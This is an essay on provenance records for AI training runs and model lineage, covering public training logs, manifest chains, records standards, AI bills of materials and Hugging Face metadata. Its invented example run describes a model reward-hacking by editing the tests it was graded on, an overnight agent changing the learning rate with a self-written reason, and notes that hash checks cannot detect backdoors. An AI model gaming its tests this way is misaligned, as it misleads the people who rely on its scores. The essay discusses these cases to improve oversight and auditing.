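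The best-known early log is the one Meta released in 2022 for OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model. Its engineers trained the model on about 1,000 processors over two months, restarted it by hand 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. They recorded what failed and what they tried next, including several cuts to the learning rate when the loss began to diverge. The logbook is so informative partly because someone had to be there to restart the run by hand and left a note about it.

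When software handles the failures in a training run, staff no longer record them, so a count exists only if the recovery software logs one. Meta's training run for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, and software handled nearly all of them. Marin's 535-billion-parameter run in 2026 interrupted staff even less. Hall (2026) writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that hardware failures happen, the system recovers and the team has not needed a pager for its on-call engineers, but he does not say how many failures there were.

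Marin's 32B run, which the project trained in 2025 largely with one full-time employee, is the more useful log for provenance because so much went wrong. These are the main changes in the retrospective:

| Step | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18,500 | Three groups of processors instead of four, with a smaller batch | Spare capacity dried up |
| 21,010 | Move to reserved hardware, with the original batch size | Spare processors were no longer reliable |
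| About 56,400 | Stricter limit on gradients, from 1.0 to 0.2 | Sudden spikes in the loss |
| 72,233 | New filter to shrink unusually large updates | The spikes continued |
| About 74,000 to 80,000 | Filter off | Accident |
| 80,000 | New design for the model's attention layers | The spikes had become unavoidable |
| 160,000 | Final stage with a different data mixture | Planned |

Marin also added a rule that skips suspicious updates, but the retrospective does not give the step at which it did so. Developers would be tempted to leave out an entry like the accident with the filter, which Marin thinks may have contributed to the instability that followed.

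Some of the work left no trace in the finished weights. At step 80,000 the team tried to rescue the run with a rebuilt optimizer state and then with a different optimizer, and abandoned both attempts. It later trained a complete first version of the final stage, called Bison, discarded it, and trained a second, Mantis, from the same checkpoint at step 160,000. Bison used 1.07 trillion tokens, about a seventh of all the training excluding the short rescue attempts. A list of the final model's ancestors would omit Bison, but Marin chose the data and shuffling method for Mantis because of what went wrong in Bison. To explain why the model is as it is, the developer also has to keep records of discarded runs.

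The 535B run finished on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens. Dial's chart of the loss marks five changes: a new method of dividing work among the processors, two changes to the data mixture and two increases in the length of text that the model sees at once. Early in the run, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), an announcement by Open Athena, which houses the project, pointed to a public prediction of the model's score on a standard benchmark. A dated prediction is a good record of what the team believed at the time, and is much harder to adjust to fit the outcome than an account written afterwards. In an earlier retrospective on its 8B model, the Marin team warns that it wrote the account after the run and that it may contain small inaccuracies.

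Marin's material is scattered across several services. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* links each experiment to a GitHub discussion, a W&B report and a one-line conclusion, such as which tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) worked best. An archivist would like this because it keeps the decision together with the argument for it. But *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) says that everything needed to reproduce Snowball, a model Marin released in October 2026, is public "on GitHub and Discord". Discord is a chat service where people can edit and delete their messages, so it is a poor place for the only copy of a decision.

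Ai2's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has tidier records. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by a member of the team, the release includes the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs. Amirkhanyan and colleagues started from Ai2's initial weights and repeated the first stage of pretraining, 1.41 million steps and 5.93 trillion tokens. Their loss followed Ai2's published curve to the end, which is strong evidence that the public files contain what is needed to repeat this stage. However, the byline includes Ai2's own team, so this was not a test by outsiders working only from the files.

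A summary of a training run can be true and still mislead. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model that finished training "with zero loss spikes". In AI Council's *Model Systems*, the abstract of a talk about the same run, the speaker promises to cover "the six changes we shipped at once" when routing, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model, began to collapse. Both statements may well be true, because the loss can stay smooth while routing fails. Since the engineers made all six changes together, even a perfect log could not show which worked.

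### Errors that logging exposed or hid

Bison is also the clearest public case of a provenance error. It scored about 22 points below the weakest model in Marin's comparison on GSM8K, a test made up of school mathematics problems. When the team put the same questions in a different format, the result looked much more reasonable. The team traced the difference to the training data, which included a file of GSM8K test questions. The model had seen them there without the special tags used in the standard version of the test, and it did worse when the tags appeared.

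Marin had already corrected its preprocessing code to leave that file out, but the cluster still stored a copy of the uncorrected dataset, and the run read that copy. An auditor who checked the latest code would have concluded that the data was clean. Comparing a hash of the files the training program opened with the hash of the corrected dataset would have revealed the error.

Marin's data records have improved since then. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a register of 152 source datasets for the project's most recent large run and links to one fixed version of both the register and the processing code. The software removed 13.66 billion tokens from documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark. This is a good account of what the pipeline should have produced, but after Bison, one would still want proof of what the training program read.

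Comparing two measurements can expose an error that neither would reveal alone. Near step 190,000 of the Bison run, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, but the loss on separate validation text did not move. Marin inferred that the model was fine and that the data had changed. Its shuffling formula, which computed each item's place from two constants, had left similar documents close together. In work by Amirkhanyan and colleagues, a data loader bug made their model seem to be beating the original on training loss, and only tests on unseen text revealed that it was memorising its training data.

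Other faults are too brief to show up in a sparse log. In trial runs before the 535B launch, Dial found that the weights of the model's last layer could suddenly collapse in size. This happened in roughly one step in 10,000 and in one run in ten, because of incorrect arithmetic in a calculation spread over several processors. He had set aside time to look through many plots by hand for problems he had not anticipated.

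### A chain of manifests in SLAI T-Rex

A tracker covers training well enough, but a model passes through several programs between the training run and its use. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that logging and documentation tools usually cover one stage and rarely connect with the next. Many of the studies describe only prototypes.

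*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a July report by the AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes a working attempt to connect them. The team further trained two of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models to solve planning problems such as scheduling and transport. At each of five stages, software writes a manifest, a file that lists what the stage used and produced:

1. Continued pretraining, in which the model reads more text on the subject, produces a snapshot of the configuration and a note of where the run saved its checkpoint.
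2. Fine-tuning produces the same, and the system checks whether the path from which this run loaded its starting checkpoint matches the path where the earlier run saved one.
3. A converter turns the checkpoint into the format in which the team serves it, and records the source run, the checkpoint's step number and the earlier lineage.
4. The program that launches the model for users reads the converter's manifest and adds the name and network address under which the model will run.
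5. The evaluation software can read the launch manifest and attach the whole chain to a benchmark score.

Each manifest is stored beside the files it describes, with a copy in a central registry, so the history travels with the model much as an event history travels with a record in MoReq2010. The team identifies a model by the manifest in its weights folder rather than relying on the name and address under which it is served.

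The system's most original feature is that it grades every link by the evidence for it. "Exact manifest" means one stage read the previous stage's manifest directly. "Path match" means the system inferred the link from two matching file paths, and "missing" means it found too little evidence to make a link. A fourth grade, for links inferred from logs, is reserved for future use. Records systems rarely show how uncertain a link is, and a standard for AI would benefit from including such grades.

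But a matching path is weak evidence, because the paths would still match if someone overwrote the checkpoint between the two runs, and the manifest fields the team lists do not include a hash. Old runs can be added to the registry later from whatever files survive, but the registry does not distinguish links made at the time from links pieced together months later. The last link is optional, so a score can appear without being connected to the chain. The chain also starts with DeepSeek's finished weights, so it does not cover the data DeepSeek used.

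The team logs its training measurements every 500 steps, so a fault that affected only one step would have a 1 in 500 chance of falling on a logged step.

### What the largest developers publish

Frontier companies publish much less about their runs. The system cards Anthropic and OpenAI release with new models mainly report tests of the finished model and describe the training data in broad categories. Open Athena calls Marin's 535B run the largest open and live training run in history. If that is right, nobody has yet published a comparable running log for a trillion-parameter model.

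The June technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, a model with one trillion parameters, covers more than a system card usually does, including Microsoft's methods for pretraining and reinforcement learning (Microsoft AI, 2026). Microsoft also states that it trained the model from scratch on "clean, enterprise-grade data" and "without distillation from third-party models". Distillation means training one model on the output of another. As with Anthropic's denial about user transcripts, a reader would need a complete list of the data to check this. The reader would also need Microsoft's definition of distillation, since ordinary web pages now contain a good deal of text generated by other companies' models.

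The companies presumably have far better records internally. No one can train a model of this size for months without keeping full checkpoints, saved configurations and detailed measurements, at least until the run ends. It is harder to guess what they keep after release, and whether anyone has linked the files across teams and model generations. Engineers need the files to finish the run and have less reason to look after them afterward.

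## A training run written as an event history

The DLM Forum designed event histories for items such as contracts and folders, but the format can also describe a training run. The run below, including its people, model and numbers, is invented.

### An invented run

A laboratory wants to make a pretrained model with 70 billion weights better at mathematics and programming. It trains the model for 6,000 steps by reinforcement learning, at about 20 steps an hour, and saves a checkpoint every 500 steps. Dev Mehta, an engineer, looks after the run. Karin Holt decides which models to release, Sam Okoro manages the records, and an AI agent watches the run at night.

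| Event | Time and step | Function and user | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 September, 09:00, step 0 | Create run, Mehta | The run now exists, with starting checkpoint 3f9a… and configuration 1 | Better mathematics and coding |
| 2 | 5 September, 11:00, step 1,000 | Save checkpoint, training program | A new checkpoint exists, with hash a1c4… | None (scheduled) |
| 3 | 7 September, 00:10, step 1,730 | Resume run, recovery program | Current step: 1,730 becomes 1,500 | A machine failed at 23:30 |
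| 4 | 8 September, 11:10, step 2,200 | Change data mixture, Mehta | Coding tasks: 30% becomes 50%. Mathematics tasks: 70% becomes 50% | Coding scores had stopped rising |
| 5 | 10 September, 03:10, step 3,000 | Change learning rate, night agent | 0.000002 becomes 0.000001 | Scores had become unstable |
| 6 | 11 September, 09:10, step 3,600 | Replace reward function, Mehta | Program 77d0… becomes program c25e… | The model was editing the tests |
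| 7 | 18 September, 15:00 | Approve checkpoint from step 6,000, Holt | Status: "candidate" becomes "approved" | It passed the release tests |
| 8 | 2 October, 10:00 | Destroy checkpoint from step 3,500, Okoro | Time of destruction: empty becomes 2 October, 10:00 | Rejected as a candidate |

The table omits 11 routine saves, which bring the history to 19 events.

In event 6, Mehta changed the reward function because the model was cheating. The first function gave full marks to any program that passed a set of tests, and the model had learned to edit the tests. Mehta noticed this in the checkpoint from step 3,500, which he had hoped to put forward for release. He let the run continue with a new function that also checks whether the tests are intact.

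### Field by field

| MoReq2010 field or feature | Equivalent in the run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| System identifier | Identifier of the run, a checkpoint, a dataset or an event | Carries over |
| Participating identifiers | Everything the event affected | Carries over |
| Change entry for a setting | Old and new learning rate or data mixture | Carries over |
| Roles | Who may change settings, approve a checkpoint or destroy one | Carries over |
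| Residual record | What remains of the checkpoint from step 3,500 | Carries over if the system records hashes |
| Timestamps | When the event happened | Needs the step number and the attempt |
| Function identifier | The kind of action, such as "replace reward function" | Needs new codes |
| Event comment | The reason | Needs to be compulsory for more actions |
| User identifier | The person, program or agent that acted | Needs more fields for agents |
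| External error log | Hardware failures | Needs a matching event in the run's history |
| Change entry for the weights | Old and new hash | Fails |

Settings fit the format best. To find out how the laboratory was training the model at step 2,500, an investigator starts from the final configuration and undoes event 6 and then event 5, which restores the original reward function and the higher learning rate. She keeps event 4, which happened at step 2,200, so half the tasks at step 2,500 were coding tasks.

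She recovers only a hash of the reward function, so the laboratory must also keep both versions of the program. They take up a few kilobytes, and she can compare them line by line to see what Mehta changed. This would not work if the reward function were itself a trained model, because the two versions would be files of weights that nobody can read.

A step number can be ambiguous after a restart. The run passed step 1,600 at 17:00 on 6 September and again at 05:10 the next morning, because it had lost 230 steps in the failure. The model may have written different answers the second time, which would have led to different weights. Events therefore need an attempt number as well as a step number to identify the state of the model.

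MoReq2010's external error log suits contracts better than training runs. A machine failure during training is not a failed records function, because it does not come from a user's request. Going back to step 1,500 also does not guarantee that everything is as it was. The recovery program might skip some data or load newer code, so the laboratory has to record the restart in the run's own history.

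MoReq2010's published list of functions has no code for "resume run" or "replace reward function". The DLM Forum planned for such additions by letting extension modules introduce new item types and industry-specific requirements. A module for AI could therefore define runs, checkpoints, and the actions that people and programs perform on them.

A standard for AI should require a reason for every unplanned change to a run, though it could exempt scheduled saves. The DLM Forum took the idea for MoReq2010's event history from ISO 23081, a standard on metadata for records, which includes why an event occurred among the things to document. But MoReq2010 makes the comment optional for most functions, so Mehta could have replaced the reward function without explanation.

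MoReq2010's roles can control who approves a checkpoint. A user can perform a function only if someone has granted that user, or a group the user belongs to, a role that includes it. The laboratory would define "approve checkpoint" as a function and include it in a role granted to Holt but not to Mehta or the agent. Holt's approval must cite the checkpoint's hash, because a name like "the September candidate" could later apply to another file.

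The invented history has no event for Mehta's rejection of the step 3,500 checkpoint on 11 September. A reader learns of it only from Okoro's comment three weeks later. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a checkpoint gate that would record such rejections. Before a model enters a trusted environment, software examines the evidence about its origin, decides whether to allow, quarantine or block it, and records every decision. The paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no results yet.

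Residual records may work better for checkpoints than for contracts, because a hash, unlike an old title or description, can't help anyone piece together what was destroyed, so the laboratory can keep it indefinitely. The laboratory would need to set the "save checkpoint" function to keep its events after the checkpoint is destroyed. Otherwise, the system might prune the event that shows when the checkpoint was made and by which run. Changes to the learning rate and reward function belong to the run, so those events would survive anyway.

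### What a pair of hashes leaves out

Because MoReq2010 locks a record's content, each checkpoint has to be a new record. The run's "latest checkpoint" field changes with each one. At step 3,500, the field's change entry would contain the hash of the step 3,000 checkpoint as the previous value and the hash of the step 3,500 checkpoint as the new value.

Anyone who has the two files can use this entry to confirm which is which. Comparing the hashes doesn't show how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether the change was large. Altering the last digit of a single weight would make the new hash look as different from the old one as an unrelated model's hash would.

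In the invented run, the model learned to cheat during this period. Both hashes are correct, the file is intact and the history is complete, but nothing in the entry indicates a problem. Tan and colleagues likewise conclude that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the model receives a rare trigger.

The laboratory has to attach evaluation results to each checkpoint to describe its behaviour. Suppose it gives every checkpoint the same 1,000 coding tasks and counts how often the model edits the tests. It finds 4 cases at step 3,000, 110 at step 3,500 and 6 at step 6,000. A reader can learn far more about what happened from these counts than from the hashes, provided the record also identifies the version of the tasks and the settings used.

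However, the laboratory can record only the measurements somebody thought to make, and nobody had a reason to count edited tests until Mehta noticed the cheating. He could count them at step 3,000 afterwards because that checkpoint still existed. Nobody has been able to make new measurements on the checkpoint from step 3,500 since 2 October. This may turn out to be a loss, because the final model descends from that checkpoint. How long to keep such files is a separate problem.

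Hashing can also hide useful information. Tan and colleagues suggest hashing a summary of the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds. This would commit a developer to its settings without revealing them to competitors. But if event 5 contained two hashes instead of two learning rates, a reader would know only that something in the summary had changed. The laboratory should keep the actual values in its own history even if it publishes only hashes.

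### Which actions count as events

The run took 6,230 training steps, including the 230 it had to repeat, and nearly every one changed all the weights. Should each step be an event? Numbering them would be no trouble. The DLM Forum recommends methods of generating identifiers that can produce up to 10 million a second on one machine. The change entries would be the problem. At 2 bytes per weight, one copy of the model takes up 140 gigabytes (GB), so storing just the previous weights for every step would require

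$$6{,}230 \times 140\ \text{GB} \approx 872\ \text{TB}$$

Entries without the weights would be small, but there would be more than 6,000 of them, nearly all alike, and an investigator would have to find the 19 useful ones. MoReq2010 lets each organisation switch off trivial events. That is too much freedom for a provenance standard, because developers might disagree about whether a change in the data mixture is trivial.

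A better criterion follows from how training works. Let $S_a$ be everything in a resumable checkpoint at step $a$, including the weights, optimizer state and random-number state. Let $c$ be the configuration and code, and $D_{ab}$ the data the program uses between steps $a$ and $b$. Then

$$S_b = F_c(S_a, D_{ab})$$

where $F_c$ stands for the training program repeating the same rule. As long as nothing interferes, the steps between $a$ and $b$ need no events of their own. This suggests the following criterion:

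*Log an action as an event if it changes the state, the data, the configuration or the code in a way the recorded plan did not already determine, or if it creates, approves, rejects or destroys a checkpoint.*

The first half of the criterion is close to the training claims that Tan and colleagues want developers to sign. These claims cover the data, code, software environment, training settings and hardware, along with a summary of the run that includes its start and end times, a checksum of its logs and the hashes of its output. Tan and colleagues attach the claims to a run and the file it produces, not to individual steps. The second half comes from records practice, where creating or destroying an item always counts as an event.

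In the invented run, the criterion selects all eight events in the table and leaves out the 6,230 steps. Event 3 changes the state, event 4 the data, and events 5 and 6 the configuration. If the original plan had included lowering the learning rate at step 3,000, event 5 would be left out because a reader could find the change in configuration 1. The criterion also adds the missing rejection on 11 September. Even with failures as frequent as Llama 3's, the log would stay manageable because restarts would add only about eight events a day.

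Reinforcement learning is a harder case, because the configuration determines which tasks the model receives but not what it writes, and its answers are part of $D_{ab}$. Treating each answer as an event would make no sense, but losing the answers would leave the training data incomplete. The laboratory can put them in a step log, a separate file with the answers, scores and measurements for each step, and include the file's hash in the next "save checkpoint" event. If someone later changed the step log, its hash would no longer match the one in the event, so the change would be detectable as long as the event itself is protected from changes.

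Storage is a poor excuse for not keeping the answers. If the model makes 512 attempts per step, averaging 4,000 tokens each, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, the whole run produces

$$6{,}230 \times 512 \times 4{,}000 \times 4\ \text{bytes} \approx 51\ \text{GB}$$

This is less than half the size of one copy of the weights.

The step log also records what automatic rules do. Adding a rule like Marin's, which skips suspicious updates, is an event because it changes the configuration. Each update the rule skips belongs in the step log. The one-step faults that Marin's engineers found in their trial runs also belong there. An event history would miss a sudden collapse in a layer's weights because nobody performs an action when it happens, but someone might find it later in a log of every step.

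The criterion's main weakness is that nobody can log a change they don't know about. When the recovery program restarted the invented run, it might have loaded a newer version of a software library that another team had installed over the weekend. The criterion counts this as an event, but no person or program would have detected and logged it. The system can catch such changes by hashing the code, software environment and data at every start and restart, and comparing the hashes with the previous set. Event 3 in the table lacks these hashes, so the reader can't be sure that the second half of the run used the same software as the first.

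### AI agents as users

At 03:10 on 10 September, an AI agent halved the learning rate. MoReq2010 has no difficulty with a user that is not a person, and the event would contain the identifier of the agent's account. For a conventional program that is usually enough, because an investigator can read the code to find out why it acted. An agent's behaviour depends on which model is behind the account and on what someone told it to do, and the account name reveals neither. Event 5 should therefore contain something like this:

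| Field | Entry in event 5 |
|---|---|
| Agent | Account "night agent", session 41 |
| Model version | Checkpoint e07b…, an earlier model from the same laboratory |
| Instruction | "Keep the run stable. You may lower the learning rate by up to half." |
| Standing rules | Hash and location of the rule file in force that night |
| Permissions | May change the learning rate, but not the data or reward function |
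| Delegated by | No other agent |
| Responsible person | Mehta, who started the session at 18:30 on 9 September |

Copying the model version into each event adds almost no data. The laboratory could instead record the version on the account, since MoReq2010 lets an organisation add its own metadata to a user, and replacing the model would then create an event in the account's history. But an investigator would have to combine two histories to interpret one action, and the change would go unrecorded if logging was off when it happened. When the laboratory retires the agent, MoReq2010's rule about former users applies as it would to a departing employee, and a residual entry for the account remains.

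The delegation field matters because agents can start other agents. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, agents at the company can run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. If a planning agent had started the night agent, the event would need to identify both agents and the person who started the planning agent, so that the learning rate could be traced to a person.

Agents already do a large share of the work at leading developers. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's production code. At Google DeepMind, agents control part of the computing budget and choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model, according to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the lab's own podcast. The lab has not disclosed how much of the budget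 the agents control.

It is harder to tell how much agents decide. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI research and development had not sped up significantly from end to end, and that agents were automating some components while humans remained involved. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. The two accounts are compatible, since such help could improve a model without making the whole process much faster. But outsiders cannot tell which changes to a Gemini training run an agent proposed, which it made, and which a person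 approved first.

Company-wide statistics don't show this either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agent use within the company, including lines of code changed and research experiments. An agent might write thousands of lines that a person designed and reviewed, or alter the rest of a training run by changing one number at night. With the fields above, a developer could count each kind of change.

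Google has published something close to these fields for an ordinary software project. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, describe an 11-hour unattended run in which the model looked for ways to speed up Google's toolkit for building agents. They include the prompts, the rule files and the human reviewers' decisions to accept two optimizations and reject four. Someone who had only the finished code would see just the two accepted optimizations, and might think better of the agent's judgement than the reviewers did.

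Agents also complicate the rule about reasons. The night agent wrote that scores had become unstable, and an agent can easily write a plausible reason like this for every action. The reason may be accurate, but readers should check it against the scores in the step log. It would help to mark whether a person or an agent wrote each reason.

### What paradata adds

Even with these additions, event 6 has only one line explaining the most important decision in the run. A reader might want to know how Mehta discovered the cheating, whether he considered going back to an earlier checkpoint, and why he thought the new reward function would be enough.

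Archivists call this kind of material paradata. InterPARES, a long-running international research project on digital records, defines it as information about the procedures and tools that people use to create and process information resources, and about the people who carry out those procedures. *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) applies the concept to archivists who use AI tools on their collections. An archive that lets software sort or describe its records, for instance, should document how the software did so. The paper does not discuss model training, but a checkpoint is also an information resource, so records of how it was trained fit the definition.

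The word came from survey research. In the late 1990s the sociologist Mick Couper realised that computerised questionnaires could record keystrokes, cursor movements and scrolling as well as answers, and that researchers could use this data to see which questions confused people. Researchers later extended the term to notes that interviewers wrote in the margins. Specialists who build 3D reconstructions of ancient sites use it differently. Under their London Charter, they are meant to document the decisions behind a reconstruction so that viewers can distinguish evidence from guesswork.

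A training run produces both kinds of record. The step log and the night agent's full transcript resemble Couper's keystrokes, because software collects them as a by-product of the work. Mehta's explanation of why he kept going from step 3,600 is closer to what the London Charter calls for, and it exists only if he writes it. The by-products are harder to slant, since nobody composes them for a reader, but they are long and may not contain the decision. An explanation is short and useful, but its author may write it to make himself look good. A reader who has both can check one against the other.

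For event 6, the laboratory could file the following in one folder and put its identifier and hash in the event:

- the sample answers in which Mehta found the edited tests;
- the results of the 1,000 coding tasks;
- his note on the alternatives, such as returning to step 3,000 at a cost of 30 hours of training;
- any conversation in which he asked an agent to write or check the new reward function.

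Not everyone thinks the word "paradata" is necessary. Cameron and colleagues quote Mark Mudge, a specialist in digital heritage, who called the line between paradata and metadata a "distinction without a difference." He preferred the term "provenance," though he still wanted the documentation. An American panel of statisticians found the boundary meaningful but unclear. For AI developers, the label matters less than its effect on what they keep. Office rules require staff to delete drafts and working notes, and a separate category would mark the notes on a training decision as evidence.

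InterPARES's definition covers the persons who carry out a procedure, but an AI agent carried out event 5, so here the definition also needs to include the agent's model version and instructions. Cameron and colleagues describe AI as an unfamiliar nonhuman agency in archives, so this change would be in keeping with their argument.

The burden falls mostly on the people who have to write the explanations and answer for their accuracy, and engineers in the middle of a failing run have other work to do. Software can also collect the by-products without the subject's knowledge, a problem survey researchers encountered early. Cursor movements alone can predict a person's age and gender with significant accuracy. Logging every keystroke would tell a laboratory a good deal about its engineers and little more about the model, so the folder for event 6 should include what Mehta looked at and decided,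 but not how fast he typed.

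## Fine-tunes, merges and distilled models

The invented run started from an existing checkpoint, 3f9a…, and its event history does not show where that checkpoint came from. To trace the final model's ancestry, a reader has to go back through earlier runs, possibly at other companies. People usually trace a document's past through its version history, but this method does not suit models.

### Why version numbers are not enough

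Every state in a version history follows exactly one earlier state. This works for a contract, because version 1.2 is just version 1.1 with some edits. Models descend from other models in messier ways:

- A fine-tune has a base model and a dataset as parents. A hundred developers might fine-tune the same base model in one week, and none of their models would be the next version of it. Whether any of them counts as a new model in law is a separate matter.
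- A merge combines the weights of several models, usually without further training.
- A distilled model learns from the output of another model, its teacher. It can start from new random weights, in which case it never contains any of the teacher's.

In the simplest kind of merge, the developer takes a weighted average of models with the same layout:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \alpha_1\theta_1 + \alpha_2\theta_2 + \dots + \alpha_n\theta_n, \qquad \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_n = 1$$

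Such a model has $n$ parents, and its record should include the shares $\alpha_i$ as well as the parents' names.

Model names are a poor substitute for recorded lineage. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, and all its ancestors are fine-tunes of the Mistral model, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) describe in *modelDNA*. The only number in its name gives its size, 7 billion parameters. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) had to split names from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, into segments by hand, because developers pack the base model, language, variant and version into one string.

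Cesarano and Monperrus instead use a lineage graph, in which points are artifacts such as datasets and checkpoints, and arrows are the transformations between them. Several arrows can lead into or out of one model. They also want the graph to include decisions, such as the safety threshold that determined which candidate a company released. Holt's approval in the invented run would be one such decision.

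### A small family in PROV

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for such graphs. An entity is a thing, such as a file, and can be "derived from" another entity. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

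Suppose the invented laboratory builds a family of models from checkpoint 3f9a…, called Base. Mehta's run turns Base into Maths, and his colleague Ana Silva fine-tunes Base on dialogues to make Chat. She then merges Maths and Chat, weighted 60% and 40%, to make Blend. The night agent has Blend answer two million questions, and Mehta uses the answers to train Mini, a much smaller model that starts from random weights.

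| Entity | Activity that generated it | Derived from | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Reinforcement learning | Base, tasks | Mehta |
| Chat | Fine-tuning | Base, dialogues | Silva |
| Blend | Merging | Maths, Chat | Silva |
| Answers | Answering questions | Blend, questions | Night agent, on behalf of Mehta |
| Mini | Distillation | Answers | Mehta |

In PROV's own notation, the last row becomes:

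`wasGeneratedBy(Mini, distillation)`
`used(distillation, Answers)`
`wasDerivedFrom(Mini, Answers)`
`wasAssociatedWith(distillation, Mehta)`

The row for Answers shows that Mini was distilled from Blend. None of Blend's weights went into Mini, but a reader can trace Mini to Answers, then to Blend, and eventually to the data behind Base. If the laboratory left out that row, Mini would appear unrelated to any other model.

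PROV treats using something and deriving from it as separate claims. If Silva tried several mixtures on a set of test questions before settling on 60 to 40, the merging activity used those questions. Two laboratories might reasonably differ on whether to record Blend as derived from them too.

PROV's basic "derived from" relation also does not distinguish a fine-tune from a merge or a distilled model, and it has no standard attribute for the 60 and the 40. Users can add their own types and attributes, so a standard for AI could define the ones it needs. The graph can stay small because each activity can point to the event history of the run.

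### Records standards and AI bills of materials

Records standards link items mostly for filing. MoReq2010 links a record to its folder, its class and any duplicates. The cancelled American standard required software to link a superseded record to its successor, which again produces a list of versions. A laboratory could add a "parents" field to either kind of system, but other laboratories would have no agreed way to read it.

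A bill of materials is a manufacturer's list of the parts in a product. Software companies have adopted the idea, and an AI bill of materials extends it to models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, among the three dominant formats for software. SPDX has an AI profile with fields such as hyperparameters and energy use, but the core of the standard defines the links between items.

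| What the record should show | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model of a fine-tune | "ancestorOf" relationship | "ancestors", under the component's pedigree |
| Training data | "trainedOn" relationship | "datasets", in the model card |
| Parents of a merge | Several ancestors, without shares | Several ancestors, with shares only in free-text notes |
| Teacher of a distilled model | No specific relationship | No specific field |

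A developer could list a teacher as an ancestor, but a reader would probably assume that the student contains the teacher's weights. CycloneDX can also describe the workflow that produced a model, though the developer would have to explain the teacher's role in their own words. Neither format has a specific link for a model that only graded the new model's answers during reinforcement learning, or for a discarded run, like Marin's Bison, that led the team to change the data.

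Cesarano and Monperrus object that AI bills of materials describe single artifacts without connecting them. The formats can record connections in their ancestor fields, but the objection is fair in practice. A link to a parent is of little use if the parent has no bill of its own, or if the link identifies the parent by name instead of by hash.

### What developers declare on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million models in July 2026. Developers can name a model's parent in the `base_model` field, but they don't have to, and Bin Adil and Aamir point out that nobody verifies the entry.

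*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of about 1.5 million models specified a parent. An empty parent field is not always an omission, because some models were trained from scratch and have no parent.

Estimates of how many models have general documentation differ. Horwitz and colleagues report that more than half the models had no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted about 1.25 million cards for 1.86 million models, or 67%, in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Growth alone cannot explain the difference, because the number of cards would have had to rise by more than the number of models. The two teams may have counted different things as cards. Laufer and colleagues also found that a child model's card tends to be shorter than its parent's,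 with a larger share of template and automatically generated text.

Popular models are not much better documented. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used OWASP's generator to produce CycloneDX files for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The files scored 54 out of 100 for completeness on average, and 39% of them named a dataset. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Several fields, including the one for training information, were empty in every file, which suggests that the generator never fills them, whatever the developer wrote. The score does not include a field for a parent model, so a file could get full marks without naming one.

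Some of the missing information is in places software does not normally check. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derived models whose base was known. With the structured metadata removed, taking the first model mentioned in the card's text gave the right base about 54% of the time. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) had to combine several metadata sources to trace descent up to February 2026, because no single field was complete.

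Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) went further in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* by predicting missing metadata. Of their 317,133 language models, more than half lacked a licence or a label for how the developer had made them, such as fine-tuning or merging. They trained classifiers to predict these labels from each model's tags and configuration file, which raised the number of chains with every step labelled from 31,795 to 131,788. The predicted labels are good guesses and should be marked as such, much as SLAI T-Rex grades its links. But they suggest that missing labels had hidden about three-quarters of the chains, and that many seemingly isolated merges were part of longer sequences.

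The configuration file for a chatbot called rockchatbot includes the line `"_name_or_path": "microsoft/DialoGPT-small"`. The software recorded where it had loaded the starting model from. A provenance standard should rely on entries like this wherever possible, because they don't depend on anyone remembering to fill in a form.

### LAION-5B and tracing forwards

Most questions about ancestry concern a model's sources, but in December 2023 developers needed to find the models descended from a dataset. The Stanford Internet Observatory had identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. The Observatory recommended that developers retire the models trained on it and stop distributing them where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that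 nobody could list those models because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it.

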